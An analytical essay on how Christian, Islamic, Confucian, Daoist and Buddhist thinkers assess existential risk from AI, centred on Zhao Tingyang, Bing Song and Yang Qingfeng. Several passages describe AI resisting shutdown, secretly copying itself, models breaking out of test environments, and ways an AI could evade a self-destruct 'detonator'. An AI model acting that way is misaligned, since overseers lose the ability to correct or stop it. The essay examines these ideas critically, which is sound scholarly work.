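Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises Pope Leo on AI, calls Peter Thiel a "political theologian" in his essay "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned at the Stake?", according to The Monastery. The Monastery lists AI safety researchers and Leo among the people Thiel accuses. Benanti works for Leo, so he is hardly neutral. He has also warned that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence "without sufficient oversight", according to Transformer.

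### The charge of playing God

Thiel wants Christians to be less afraid of new technology, but the older complaint that inventors are playing God, or doing what only God may do, gives them a reason to fear it more. *AI and East Asian Philosophical and Religious Traditions* (2024), an article by three scholars at North American schools of religion and theology, traces much Christian caution about AI to this idea. It notes that the first heart surgeons met similar objections, which faded as the operations became normal and saved lives.

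The theologian Ted Peters answers the charge from within Christianity. He asks whether scientists who make life-saving technology are really "violating the sacred". Peters argues that people should create for the good, as God does, with caution and sound judgement. On this view, making an AI isn't wrong in itself, but it is wrong to make one only to see whether it can be done. Jewish legend is similarly tolerant. In the Prague story, Rabbi Loew sins by forgetting the Sabbath, and nobody blames him for making the golem.

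Heart surgery is a comforting precedent only up to a point, because a failed early operation killed one patient and surgeons learned from it. The technical case for fearing AI is about a failure that might leave nobody to learn from it. Peters's demand for caution could therefore be very strict in practice, depending on what one thinks AI can do.

Playing God and idolatry are also different accusations. The first is an objection to making the machine, so it would apply even if the machine were harmless. Idolatry is about how people treat the machine afterwards. The Vatican makes this second accusation, as does the Patheos blogger who worries that people will regard their own work as divine. Neither accusation implies that AI will kill anyone, so a Christian who makes both could be deeply unhappy about AI and still think that Coxon is wrong.

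The charge makes little sense to many people in East Asia. The three scholars note that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions don't assume a creator whose role people could usurp, and don't rank humans above other life. Some Chinese philosophers in these traditions conclude that there is less to fear, but the scholars' own conclusion is more mixed. If all beings are connected, they reason, an AI that damages one part of life damages the rest, so harm to the climate matters as much as harm to people. They would also worry about harm *to* AI, including from users who abuse their chatbots. Christians who ask whether AI threatens humanity's special place are unlikely to start by asking about harm to AI.

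### Whether God would allow it

Some believers think their faith rules out the worst outcome. In an essay written in November 2023 for a report by Imagining the Digital Future, one contributor argues that fear of the singularity is "legitimate" for anyone without classical religious faith, and that an unbeliever who isn't afraid is naive. Believers, in this view, can be calm because a good and all-powerful being created humans for a purpose, and nobody can build a machine powerful enough to cancel it.

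This is an unusual defence of calm because it includes so much of the case for alarm that an atheist who found it persuasive would have to become more frightened.

Belief that God will protect humanity gives believers less reassurance than it seems to. In Genesis, God lets a flood kill everyone except one family, and Christians know that he has not prevented plagues or genocides since. Those who expect Christ to return to a living humanity have a reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone, but an AI could kill most people, or rule the survivors, without contradicting that expectation. If God's purpose is fulfilled in heaven, even extinction on earth might not defeat it. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes Pope John Paul II's warning that humanity can turn the world into a garden or "reduce it to a pile of rubble", and Pope Leo would have little need to look for ways to stop AI from destroying humanity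 if he thought God had already ruled that out.

The essay also argues that people imagine humans becoming useless only because they mistake thinking for the most important human ability. A machine can't care for a son or feel grateful to a parent. This might console someone who fears that humans will lose their standing, but it doesn't address the fear of an AI that kills people, since an AI could do that without caring for anyone.

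Ammar Younas, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, makes a related argument from Islam in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025). He says that the fear of a powerful new kind of being is far from universal. Islamic eschatology includes the Mahdi, a rightly guided leader, and the Dajjal, a false messiah. Both have immense power, but they are part of a moral journey that God directs, not uncontrollable threats. Younas finds similar restraint in other traditions, where powerful beings arrive, live among humans and then withdraw or change. He doesn't dismiss the dangers of AI, but he wants people to approach it with less anxiety and more humility.

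Younas is right that a story about a powerful being need not end in extinction. But the contrast he draws with the West is weaker, because the Christian Antichrist resembles the Dajjal and also acts within limits set by God, and humanity outlasts both. If anything, this counts against the idea that fear of extinction by AI descends from Christian apocalypse, since that story doesn't end with everyone dead. Neither tradition can reassure people about AI unless AI is subject to the same limits, and Younas gives no reason to think it is. He also mentions dinosaurs as a reminder that powerful forms of life can come and go without a "moral apocalypse". That is true, but the dinosaurs died out, which is what people fear will happen to humans.

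Members of the same church can take opposite sides. Croft, an Anglican bishop, wanted people to pay far more attention to the risks of AI, while Pitcher, an Anglican priest, complained of hysteria. Even a single doctrine can support either side. In the 2023 essay, the belief that God made human beings for a purpose means that no machine can take their place. Leo starts from much the same belief about human dignity and concludes that people must keep control of decisions over life and the use of force. In the post that Silverman quotes, he tells people to guide the uses of AI and, "when necessary, reject" them.

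## Why some Chinese philosophers see less to fear

Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thinkers do not share Pope Leo's starting point, the belief that God gave human beings a special dignity. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song thinks this difference helps explain why existential risk from AI has caused "much less panic in China than in the West". Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, which brought Chinese philosophers and AI scientists together from late 2017. She edited the book that came out of their discussions, *Intelligence and Wisdom: AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, published in China in February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released.

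She is explaining only why Chinese philosophers are calm about existential risk, and her evidence, which comes from philosophers, doesn't show what the Chinese public thinks. She says that many Chinese philosophers do worry about AI taking away people's autonomy and purpose. Confucians seem to her the most alarmed, because robots that care for elderly parents would take over duties central to Confucian ethics.

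### Bing Song's three reasons

Song first says that none of China's three main traditions is anthropocentric, meaning that none sets human beings apart from and above the rest of nature. In the *Book of Changes*, an ancient divination manual that Confucians and Daoists both treat as a classic, heaven, earth and humanity form a trinity, and people flourish by following nature's patterns. Laozi, the traditional founder of Daoism, wrote that "Man takes his law from the earth", the earth from heaven, and heaven from the *dao*, or way. Zhuangzi, a Daoist of the fourth century BC, held that heaven, earth and humanity came into being together and are one. Buddhists give humans even less prominence, regarding them as one kind of sentient being among many, all sharing the same Buddha-nature.

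She infers from this that a being more capable than humans need not be frightening. People in these traditions have long imagined living alongside such beings, including the immortals of Daoist teaching. Someone who never thought that humans held the highest rank would not see a more capable being as taking it from them.

This is a good answer to the fear that people will survive AI but think less of themselves. It does little to address the fear of extinction. A rabbit has good reason to run from a fox even if it has no special place in nature. Likewise, the technical case for fearing extinction needs only the assumption that people would rather not die.

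Rejecting anthropocentrism could also reduce alarm by making human extinction seem a smaller loss, though a Buddhist who owes compassion to every sentient being owes it to humans too, and an AI that took over the Earth's land and energy would presumably kill many animals as well. Song also concludes that because AI is not a "natural" development, respect for nature may require people to guide it and sometimes suppress it, and she reports that many Chinese philosophers want this. Rejecting anthropocentrism can therefore support either welcoming AI or restraining it, depending on whether one sees AI as another being to live alongside or as a disturbance of nature.

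Song also thinks that people in China accept change more readily. She associates European thought with static being, whereas in the *Book of Changes* the ultimate reality is constant change. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the book: "There is no situation without a way out." Zhuangzi praised people who adapt, and Buddhists hold that everything people perceive is impermanent. She suggests that a future full of machines is less alarming to people who see change and uncertainty as normal.

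However, accepting change doesn't show that a given change is survivable. In a famous story in the *Zhuangzi*, a friend visits the philosopher Zhuangzi after his wife's death and finds him drumming on a tub and singing. Zhuangzi explains that he grieved at first, but then came to accept her death as one more change, like the passing of the seasons. Someone who took this attitude to human extinction would be calm whether or not it was likely, so others couldn't infer the odds from their calm.

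Wilhelm more hopefully adds that people can plant the seed of a new situation even when things are at their worst. Extinction, however, would leave nobody to plant it. People also consulted the *Book of Changes* to learn what was coming, including misfortune, so that they could act in time. Song values this active side of the tradition, which she calls "humanistic dynamism". A reader who adopted this attitude might put more effort into preparing for dangerous AI, and some alarm would probably help.

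Her last reason is that all three traditions look for the remedy in self-cultivation. In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his followers, Master You says that people who respect their parents and elder brothers rarely stir up chaos, so an exemplary person works on that root. Song applies this idea to AI, writing that humans may be "the crux of the problem" and won't create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves. She wants them to give up zero-sum competition and the pursuit of maximum wealth.

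This view has some merit. AI models learn from what people have written, vices included, and the competition she dislikes resembles the race that Coxon complained about. But Rabbi Loew was a good man, and his golem still ran amok. A compassionate team of engineers could likewise train a system with a goal that none of them intended. Song says only that self-cultivation is necessary. That may well be true, but it is an odd reason for calm, because AI probably won't be safe soon if people must first become kinder and less competitive.

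### Immortals, companions and machines without minds

The contributors to her book disagree about what AI could become. Gai Fei, who told the Berggruen workshop that Chinese myths often present supernatural beings as benign, is the most positive about it. She writes about Daoism as a religion whose followers seek immortality, and suggests that if superintelligence arrives, Daoists may need a new class of immortals, the "Digital Celestials". She thinks superintelligence could help people transcend their limits sooner, whether or not it is conscious. She also doubts that trying to give it human values would achieve much, since people know so little about how it would develop.

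Big Think reports that her precedent for non-organic life comes from Daoist alchemists, who gave up eating plants and swallowed crystals and metals, hoping to make their bodies as durable as those materials. Many such elixirs contained mercury or arsenic, and historians think they poisoned several Tang dynasty emperors, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

Gai's hopes are close to those of Ray Kurzweil, who also expects superintelligence to help people escape death. Geraci argues that Kurzweil's hope is a religious one in disguise. Gai's is openly religious and owes nothing to the Book of Revelation. Pengbo Liu draws a different lesson about death from the Daoist classics. *Chinese philosophy's case against preserving the dead using AI* applies Zhuangzi's ideas about change to chatbots that imitate dead people, and argues that these chatbots should help mourners eventually manage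 without them. On that reading, Zhuangzi gives little support to digital immortality. If nobody knows how a superintelligence would develop, that is at least as good a reason to delay it as to welcome it.

Li Chenyang, who writes as a Confucian, is more concerned with where AI belongs in the moral order. He thinks that for centuries people have been losing their claim to be special. Copernicus showed that the Earth is not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans have the same kind of origin as other animals, and AI now challenges the idea that intelligence sets humans apart. Li doesn't mourn this loss because he doubts humans ever had the unique essence they claimed.

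Li places AI within the Confucian philosopher Mencius's degrees of moral concern, in which people owe affection to their family, care to other people, and a more modest appreciation to things. An AI can start among things. If it learns to make moral decisions, Li would move it closer to people, without having to treat it as their equal. He suggests seeing it as a companion, a word the Confucian Zhang Zai used in the eleventh century when he called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions.

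Li sets conditions for this companion, though, and wants the main purpose of advanced AI to be benefiting humanity. For machines that look after people, he proposes an overriding ban on causing harm, in place of the humane heart that Mencius thought everyone was born with. For other machines he leans towards explicit rules, following Xunzi, a later Confucian who thought people acquire morality from society. If engineers could reliably build in either the ban or the rules, much of the technical case for pessimism would no longer hold. But Li is describing what a safe AI would be like, and Hubinger's complaint was that his company doesn't yet have a plan for making a superintelligent AI safe.

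Liu Fenghe, who draws on Buddhism, denies that machines can be conscious. He holds that only Being, the source of everything in the universe, can produce consciousness. In his view, human consciousness is a passing manifestation of Being and can't create another consciousness, so the apparent intelligence of machines merely extends the abilities of their makers. Liu still thinks people face existential risks because of their own ignorance and selfishness, and that any remedy that ignores this is futile.

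Gai's and Liu's views could each reassure a reader, but it is hard to hold both. Gai is calm because she would welcome a powerful AI. A person persuaded by Liu might be calm because no independent machine mind will ever arrive, and so no Digital Celestials will either. Song combines the two reasons for calm, saying that AI could be just another super-being and also that many Chinese philosophers are "simply not convinced" that machines will become more intelligent than people.

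That doubt was easier to hold in 2020. By late 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Anyone who still expects machines to remain below human level has to explain why progress should stop so soon. None of this refutes Liu's denial that machines are conscious, and it is hard to think of anything a machine could do that would. But the denial is little reassurance, because a misaligned system could be dangerous without being conscious.

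Gai's calm doesn't depend on AI staying weak, so progress in AI can't refute it in the same way. But that progress does make it more urgent to find out whether a powerful AI would be friendly. Stories about immortals can't settle that question, particularly because many of those immortals used to be human.

### Han Shuifa's case against pessimism

Some Chinese optimism is human-centred. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence"), the Peking University philosopher Han Shuifa (2019) takes his basic questions from Kant and wants to secure humanity's supreme position. He thinks the pessimists contradict themselves. They expect AI to keep improving until it controls or destroys people, but assume people will stay as they are. Han expects human abilities to grow too, through gene editing, implants and direct links between brains and computers.

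Han argues against refusing such changes by imagining the first modern humans debating cooked food. The cautious ones object that it will enlarge people's brains and lengthen their lives, and that a few unusually clever people will appear and make everyone less equal. They also object that houses would destroy their culture and that clothes would insult the human body. Had they won, Han says, today's problems would never have arisen, but neither would the civilization that today's conservatives are proud of.

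Cooking probably began before our species did, but the thought experiment doesn't depend on the date. It works well against people who object to any change in human nature. It is a weaker reply to the technical case, because cooked food had no goals and couldn't resist the cook. Speed is also a problem. Han cites the physicist Max Tegmark's view that biological evolution is far slower than cultural evolution. A child with edited genes would need about two decades to grow up, while AI companies release new models every few months. Brain implants might be quicker, but they would connect people to the systems whose goals are in doubt, and Han himself warns that somebody could use such a link to control a person's brain.

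Han also explains the fear culturally. He says Christianity taught that the final destiny of humanity and the world was certain, although individuals didn't know whether they would be saved. In his view, people in that tradition grew used to certainty, and AI has taken it away. This is nearly the reverse of Thelot's account. She thinks people fear AI because they still expect the ending their tradition taught, while Han thinks they are anxious because they are no longer certain of it. Both accounts would explain the same anxiety, so it is hard to see how the anxiety could support one over the other.

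Han is optimistic because he expects people to keep up with AI, but he accepts that superintelligence could lead to domination, enslavement or extinction. He even doubts that programmers could prevent this by building in human morality, because a system able to copy itself could presumably also rewrite that morality.

### Yuk Hui on feedback and the end of the world

Yuk Hui, a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong, argues in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023) that apocalyptic talk hides what is new about AI. Unlike most critics of such talk, he thinks sceptics underestimate the machines too.

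According to Hui, people who say that a computer only follows instructions are imagining something like a mechanical watch, in which each part pushes the next and one broken gear stops everything. Today's machines rely on feedback, which he calls recursivity. The result of one step goes back into the process and alters the next, so the machine can deal with accidents and improve its model of the world. Hui says this has an "astonishing power" over people who aren't ready to accept that it exists.

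He attributes the fear to a change in people's position relative to their tools. Artisans with simple tools organized their own work. Information machines increasingly organize the work now, but people still think of themselves as the centre and panic when they find that they aren't. The technology industry worsens the panic by announcing the end of one job after another. In his view, both enthusiasts and pessimists picture AI as an imitation human that will replace the original, and both expect this to end in an apocalypse. He calls the singularity a harmful myth when people present it as the near future.

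Hui would rather people stopped treating machines as humanlike, at least for now, than paused the development of AI. Machines could then serve as prostheses that help people realize their potential. He also wants to preserve *technodiversity*, a variety of technical traditions suited to different ways of life. He uses the term *cosmotechnics* for technology shaped by a culture's view of the cosmos, and he told Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, that a cosmotechnics rooted in Chinese thought might offer a different idea of progress from the Western one. Gardels had remarked that the main products of Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui conceded that people joke about Daoist robots, but he took the jokes as an invitation to consider how non-European ideas could change the course of technology.

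Hui asks why people fear AI when few now worry that trains or planes will slip out of their control. His own description of feedback suggests that people fear AI because a learning machine, unlike a train, revises its model of the world when something goes wrong. The misalignment scenario also doesn't require a humanlike machine, so people could follow his advice about stereotypes and still be afraid.

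Technodiversity might reduce the danger if it led countries to stop racing towards the same superintelligence. It might also increase the number of groups able to build one. It is hard to say which is more likely without a clearer idea of what a Chinese cosmotechnics would produce.

### Who benefits from the words "existential risk"

Dong (2025) makes a political version of the argument without drawing on the classics. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article from Tsinghua University that first appeared in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, Dong begins by asking why, if AI threatens everyone's survival, countries sign declarations about it and then go straight back to competing.

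Dong argues that defining the risk has become part of the competition. When Americans emphasize "existential risks" from "frontier models", they draw attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems and make its companies look like both the source of the danger and indispensable partners. Europeans talk about "trustworthy AI", which suits their experience as regulators. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. Because Dong includes China in the analysis, it reads less like an accusation than it might have.

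The puzzle isn't good evidence that the danger is in doubt, though. Dong contrasts AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, whose dangers are easier to measure. But governments raced to build nuclear weapons and have been slow to act on the climate, so they can evidently compete despite a widely accepted danger. Dong doesn't claim that AI is safe, and writes that "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality". Dong calls for technical research and practical safeguards regardless of how people define the risk.

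### The gardener who refused a machine

Daoism looks less relaxed about technology in the *Zhuangzi* story behind Zhang Baichun's remark about wells. Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets a gardener watering his plants with a jar he fills at a well. Zigong tells him about a machine that could irrigate a hundred plots in a day with very little labour. The gardener looks angry, then laughs. He says his teacher taught him that people with ingenious machines end up with ingenious schemes, and then with ingenious minds that lose their simplicity and stray from the Way. He knows about such machines but would be ashamed to use one.

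Li Chenyang discusses the gardener's story and agrees that people lose something when they adopt new technology. But he thinks the gardener's refusal to use the machine makes sense only if simplicity is essential to being human, which Li denies. Li may be right, but then he is correcting a Daoist classic and can't also cite it as a reason to be calm about AI. The gardener also worries about what the machine would do to his character, not that it will harm him, so his concern is closer to the Vatican's about idolatry than to Coxon's about extinction.

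In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises* (2025), Paul D'Ambrosio, an American philosopher who teaches in Shanghai, finds a more general distrust of control in the Daoist texts. He says AI's promoters hope to know, predict and control more and more of the world. Laozi thought such efforts tend to backfire. He said, for example, that there will be more robbers as laws become more conspicuous.

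The article gives a modern example from the economist Joshua Gans, who gave his daughter candy every time she helped her little brother use the toilet, so she began making him drink more water. A machine much cleverer than a child could find loopholes that nobody had imagined. Some researchers respond by designing AI that starts out unsure of what people want and learns it from their behaviour. D'Ambrosio replies that people's preferences can be bad or in conflict and that the method still reduces human values to mathematics, and he recommends humility instead of mastery.

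The candy story is a domestic version of the King Midas story, which is where the misalignment scenario begins. A Daoist who agreed with D'Ambrosio could easily become more worried about superintelligence than Song would predict, because its builders are counting on the kind of control that Laozi thought illusory. D'Ambrosio says that many of AI's most pressing problems would ease considerably if people changed how they think about and use it. That may be true, but a person's humility doesn't restrain AI that others control. He also says that Daoists reject the self-cultivation recommended in the *Analects* because they see it as another attempt to make people predictable. If he is right, Song's appeal to self-cultivation doesn't fit all three traditions equally well.

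The classics may also have limited influence on modern China. The German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk told Gardels that the instrumental reason of the Western Enlightenment, which values things as means to an end, has "colonized" the Eastern mind. He thinks Asia has therefore lost its old worldview just when that worldview has become plausible again. Gardels adds that the Communist Party, with its Marxist roots, keeps China competing on Western terms. Song concedes part of this, writing that a human-centred mindset is "still prevalent in rapidly industrializing China". If so, the absence of that mindset from the *Book of Changes* may explain why people who study the book are calm about AI, but not why the country as a whole is.

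Asia Times mentions the same three traditions but attributes Chinese calm about AI to trust in the social system, an explanation that could also apply to people who have never read the classics. On this view, people expect the institutions that guided China through industrialization to manage AI too. Their trust would justify calm only if those institutions could manage something more intelligent than the people who run them.

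Finally, Chinese thinkers disagree among themselves. Anna Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, finds the debate on AI ethics as intense in China as in the West, and counts 151 articles on the subject in the main Chinese academic database for the first half of 2025. Official documents are also mixed. A set of ethical norms from 2021 calls for "human–computer harmony and friendliness", which sounds Confucian, but also requires AI to be controllable. A year later, the foreign ministry urged governments to pay attention to worst-case scenarios.

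In *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and Intelligent Governance in the Age of AI"), the Fudan University political scientist Chen Yun (2026) recommends Zhuangzi's free wandering and the Confucian mean to people whose lives are ruled by efficiency. But Chen also warns that humans would find it very hard to resist if AI became self-aware and turned against them. Even in the book that Song edited, two philosophers, Gan Chunsong and Zhao Tingyang, think that conscious machines could be a mortal danger.

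## Chinese philosophers who think the danger is real

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote the opening essay in the Chinese edition of Song's book. The Berggruen Institute's press release *Intelligence and Wisdom* translates the essay's title as "The Infinite Advancement of Technology May Be a Dangerous Gamble". Song uses the *Book of Changes* to explain why Chinese philosophers are calm about AI, but Zhao uses it to argue that people should stop trying to build machines that can reflect on themselves.

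His interest in the subject predates ChatGPT. *The Bostrom of China?* (Ding, 2018) summarized one of his long essays for English readers, and its title compares him to Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*.

### Zhao's near and distant worries

Ding lists four near-term worries from that essay: a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, people's estrangement from one another, and AI weapons. Unemployment seems to trouble Zhao least, since earlier technological revolutions eventually created new jobs. He worries more that people will lose the experience of work. If machines do the labour and provide every service, people will stop needing each other, and entertainment will be the only experience left.

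Zhao also expects conflict over the benefits. Some things, such as power and status, are valuable only because few people have them, and he thinks longer lives and greater intelligence will go to a few as well. A ruling class that didn't age would never make way for anyone else, and the majority might prefer mutual destruction to permanent inferiority. He thinks such wars could destroy humanity before any AI did.

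The distant worry is superintelligence, but Zhao doesn't think ability makes a machine dangerous. AlphaGo Zero, for example, can beat anyone at the board game Go but threatens nobody. He says people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however capable it is, and that the threat begins when a machine has a will of its own.

Zhao calls this change an *existential upgrade*, in which one kind of being becomes a higher kind. A technological upgrade only improves what something can do. He points out that many fish and viruses function almost perfectly without having become a higher form of life. In his view, today's AI is a *Turing machine*, the mathematical model of a computer that follows fixed rules, and it can't examine those rules. Asked for the last digit of pi, it would calculate forever, whereas a person would see that the question can't be answered. A "super-Turing machine"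 could examine its own rules and write new ones. Zhao doubts that a Turing machine could become one unaided, so scientists would have to give it this ability.

This part of the argument is dated, since a current chatbot can explain that pi has no last digit. Zhao expected AI to answer hard mathematical questions one day, but thought it would be computing, not thinking. That distinction is harder to defend now that AI systems have solved open problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. But if Zhao underestimated these machines, he has more reason to worry, because the line he doesn't want anyone to cross may be closer than he thought. He suggests that full command of a language amounts to a capacity for self-awareness, because people can use a language to describe that language. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's 2022 book,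 Zhou reports a related fear that an AI might invent its own universal language and use it to redefine every program.

Zhao compares the makers of such a machine to God, who gave humans free will and then couldn't control what they thought or did. This was safe for God because he was still infinitely more powerful, but people would be giving free will to something stronger than themselves. Zhao says they would have created their own overlord. He objects even to a benevolent one, because humans would lose authority over their own existence, which counts as an existential risk even if nobody dies.

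Zhao doesn't expect giving AI good values to help. People's values conflict, so an AI that learned one set would oppose everyone who held another. If engineers installed a moral code that served only humans, a self-aware machine would probably treat it as a virus and delete it. Zhao would prefer a machine with no desires or values at all, which he likens to the Buddha-nature. In *Journey to the West*, the gods imprison the rampaging Monkey King under a mountain but still consider him dangerous, and he stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha.

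But any system that pursues a goal prefers some outcomes to others, and in the misalignment scenario this is enough to make it resist being switched off. The models that broke out of their test environments in summer 2026 didn't need to be self-aware to do it. Zhao therefore misses much of the danger that worries Hubinger, and banning only self-aware AI wouldn't prevent it.

### A limit from the *Book of Changes*

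Zhao's case for a ban rests on *shengsheng*, a term from the *Book of Changes* that roughly means life continuing and flourishing. He thinks modern people ask whether a technology is possible but not whether it helps life continue. He supports this with the history of *zuo*, the Chinese word for making. Most scholars think the oldest form of the character shows someone making a shirt collar, but Zhao sees a foot pushing a plough into the soil. Either way, it shows people making something they needed to survive. He concludes that nobody should develop a technology that could destroy the species, because it would defeat the purpose of making things.

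The origin of a character helps explain why Zhao and Song take such different advice from the same book, though it can't show whether AI is dangerous. Song finds in the book an ease with constant change, while Zhao finds a limit on change, because life has to survive to keep changing.

Zhao also has a cultural explanation for why people build AI. He traces the ambition to medieval scholars who studied all of creation to understand God and came to see humans as its most remarkable part. Later philosophers, including Descartes and Kant, made human beings the lawgivers of the world. People then came to believe they could redefine themselves as they liked, and AI and gene editing are the latest result. This is close to Noble's history of technology as a religious project, but Zhao applies it to the builders, not to those who fear them. It makes him more worried, because if the ambition is that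 old and deep, people are unlikely to give it up when someone points out the risk.

### Energy, a detonator and *tianxia*

Zhao proposes several conditions for living safely with superintelligence. The first is almost unlimited energy, from efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that humans and machines needn't compete for it. But this wouldn't remove the cause of conflict Zhao emphasizes most, which is that a self-aware machine would want its freedom. A system with an open-ended goal could also use up land and materials, however much electricity it had.

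His second condition is a self-destruct program that goes off if the AI tries to alter its own code or delete the program. He calls it a "Gödelian Program Detonator", after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements it can't prove. Zhao hopes every AI will likewise have a weak point it can't remove. Gödel's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because being unable to prove a statement is very different from being unable to delete a piece of code. An AI might also leave its own code alone and build a successor without the detonator.

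Zhao calls the detonator a "philosophical fancy" and raises problems with it himself. The AI might crack the program, or it might go mad and destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for everything, which would also be a disaster. He concludes that the only sure protection is to prohibit all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

A prohibition needs someone to enforce it everywhere, so Zhao turns to *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese term for the whole world as a single political order. He thinks individually rational decisions can't add up to collectively rational ones, because each person or country gains by going ahead while everyone shares the danger. His version of *tianxia* makes the world one political unit, with no country outside it. Its members put avoiding harm to each other ahead of maximizing their own gains. Its test for progress, which he calls *Confucian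 improvement*, is that a change that benefits anyone must benefit everyone. Economists use a weaker test, Pareto improvement, which requires only that nobody ends up worse off. A treatment that let only the rich live to 200 might pass the economists' test but would fail Zhao's.

*Tianxia* is the condition that best fits the danger because it addresses the race that Coxon complained about. It is also the hardest to meet. Zhao admits that humanity doesn't yet have the good politics it requires, and a world order would probably take much longer to build than the next few generations of AI. *Tianxia* is also almost exactly what Thiel fears, a global authority that people accept because they are afraid of AI. Zhao himself warns that a small elite could use advanced technology to hold power permanently, and a world authority that controlled the most dangerous technology would need some protection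 against becoming such an elite. His three principles describe how the authority should behave, but not who could remove it if it didn't.

In *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind*, Zhao (2027) adds three essays from the ChatGPT era to six earlier ones. Judging by their titles, the new essays move away from safety and discuss the problems AI raises about knowledge, how consciousness reflects on itself, and a new Enlightenment with "verb-based thinking". "Bi-subjectivities" suggests a world with two kinds of subject, human and machine, which he hoped to prevent in his earlier essays. He still includes an earlier essay, "The Legitimate Limits of the Future".

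### Gan Chunsong on kinship

Gan Chunsong, a philosopher at Peking University, fears that AI and biotechnology will disrupt natural conception and birth, and with them a society founded on kinship. He reasons from the Confucian view that people become fully human through their relationships, beginning with the affection between parents and children, and that everyone is a link between ancestors and descendants. He doesn't expect technical change to slow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotion, and Order*, Gan (2021) describes a cycle in which each technical breakthrough changes how people produce things, which prompts further breakthroughs.

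Confucian ideas can lead to alarm that many Westerners wouldn't feel, or would feel less strongly. A Confucian may see a child grown in a laboratory as cut off from the relationships that make people human, while someone who thinks of humans as independent rational individuals sees one more individual. Companion robots raise a similar problem, because they can make an old man less lonely without being his children.

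Gan's other fear does not depend on Confucian premises, and Čapek's audience would have understood it at once. He is horrified by the idea of self-aware machines that manage their own emotions. He says nobody can predict how far they would define their own goals, or how they might use their physical and mental superiority to protect their interests.

If people can't avoid living with conscious machines, Gan wants the machines to have feelings, above all family affection. Zhao thinks that giving an AI emotions is the surest way to make it dangerous. Zhao seems to have the better argument here, because family affection is partial. A machine that learned well from Mencius to care more for relatives than for strangers might decide that other machines were its relatives and favor them over people.

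### Yang Qingfeng and the Fudan report

Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, has worked on superintelligence more systematically than either of them. The university's *Exploring the Ethical Frontier of Machines and Humanity’s Future* (2025) describes an April 2025 forum on "ultraintelligent machines", which he said was meant to bring together different perspectives.

Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, sorts the vocabulary by discipline. Philosophers speak of an existential problem, social scientists of ontological risk, and natural scientists of catastrophic risk. So he treats "catastrophic risk" as the scientists' name for the dangers of superintelligence, and he reviews four scientific responses to it:

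- *Scientist AI*, proposed by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Yang notes that critics often find the idea too idealistic.
- *Superalignment* means aligning systems much more intelligent than people. Yang thinks its logic is solid except for one paradox, that the weak would have to defeat the strong.
- Feeding a model synthetic data might make its performance collapse and so delay superintelligence. This is controversial.
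- *Distillation*, which normally means training one model on another's outputs, might serve to weaken a superintelligent system.

He also considers a "Gödel bomb", which sounds very much like Zhao's detonator, and says that its proposer has abandoned it. He himself proposes that a superintelligent AI's highest principle should be to treat human beings as ends, in Kant's sense. If people ordered it to shut down, it would do so without arguing or secretly copying itself.

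This describes how a safe system would behave, but not how to build one. The principle could even work against the behaviour Yang wants. An AI running a hospital might conclude that treating its patients as ends meant refusing to shut down.

In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a Fudan report for the 2026 World AI Conference, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) question how others define the danger. They examine the international AI safety report that Bengio chaired, the World Economic Forum's survey of global risks, Google DeepMind's levels of AI capability, a framework from Concordia AI, and the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into four levels of risk. They reject three assumptions they find in these approaches: that AI develops continuously, that it comes in neat levels, and that it is a tool.

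In the Chinese edition, which came out in July, Yang and his colleagues distinguish empirical risks, such as misinformation, misuse and deception by AI, from ontological risks, which change how human beings exist. They associate superintelligence with the ontological kind. They argue that the usual method of identifying a risk, estimating its probability and then managing it will fail, because AI also changes the people who make the estimates.

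They call this "spherical risk", after Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared spaces, from the "bubble" of a couple to the "globe" of a nation. Their main example is Jonathan Gavalas, an American who formed an emotional bond with Google's chatbot Gemini and later killed himself. His father is suing Google. They see the relationship as a distorted bubble, in which only Gavalas had emotional needs and Gemini could bear no responsibility. The concept helps with cases like this one, but Gemini is not superintelligent, and one man's death shows little about whether a superintelligent system would take control of everyone.

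Yang and colleagues recommend what they call an *intelligent contract* between humans and AI. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The AI monitors its own interactions for situations that its ethical rules don't cover.
2. If two of its duties conflict, such as saving a life and protecting someone's privacy, it marks the action as both required and forbidden, and stops.
3. It explains the conflict in ordinary language to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
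4. The committee decides, and its decision becomes a new rule for the system.

They want to catch at least 90% of such conflicts and to expand from regional trials to the whole world within three years. They also propose an "Ethicist AI" to arbitrate when the contract's terms are unclear and to call everyone together when the terms need revising.

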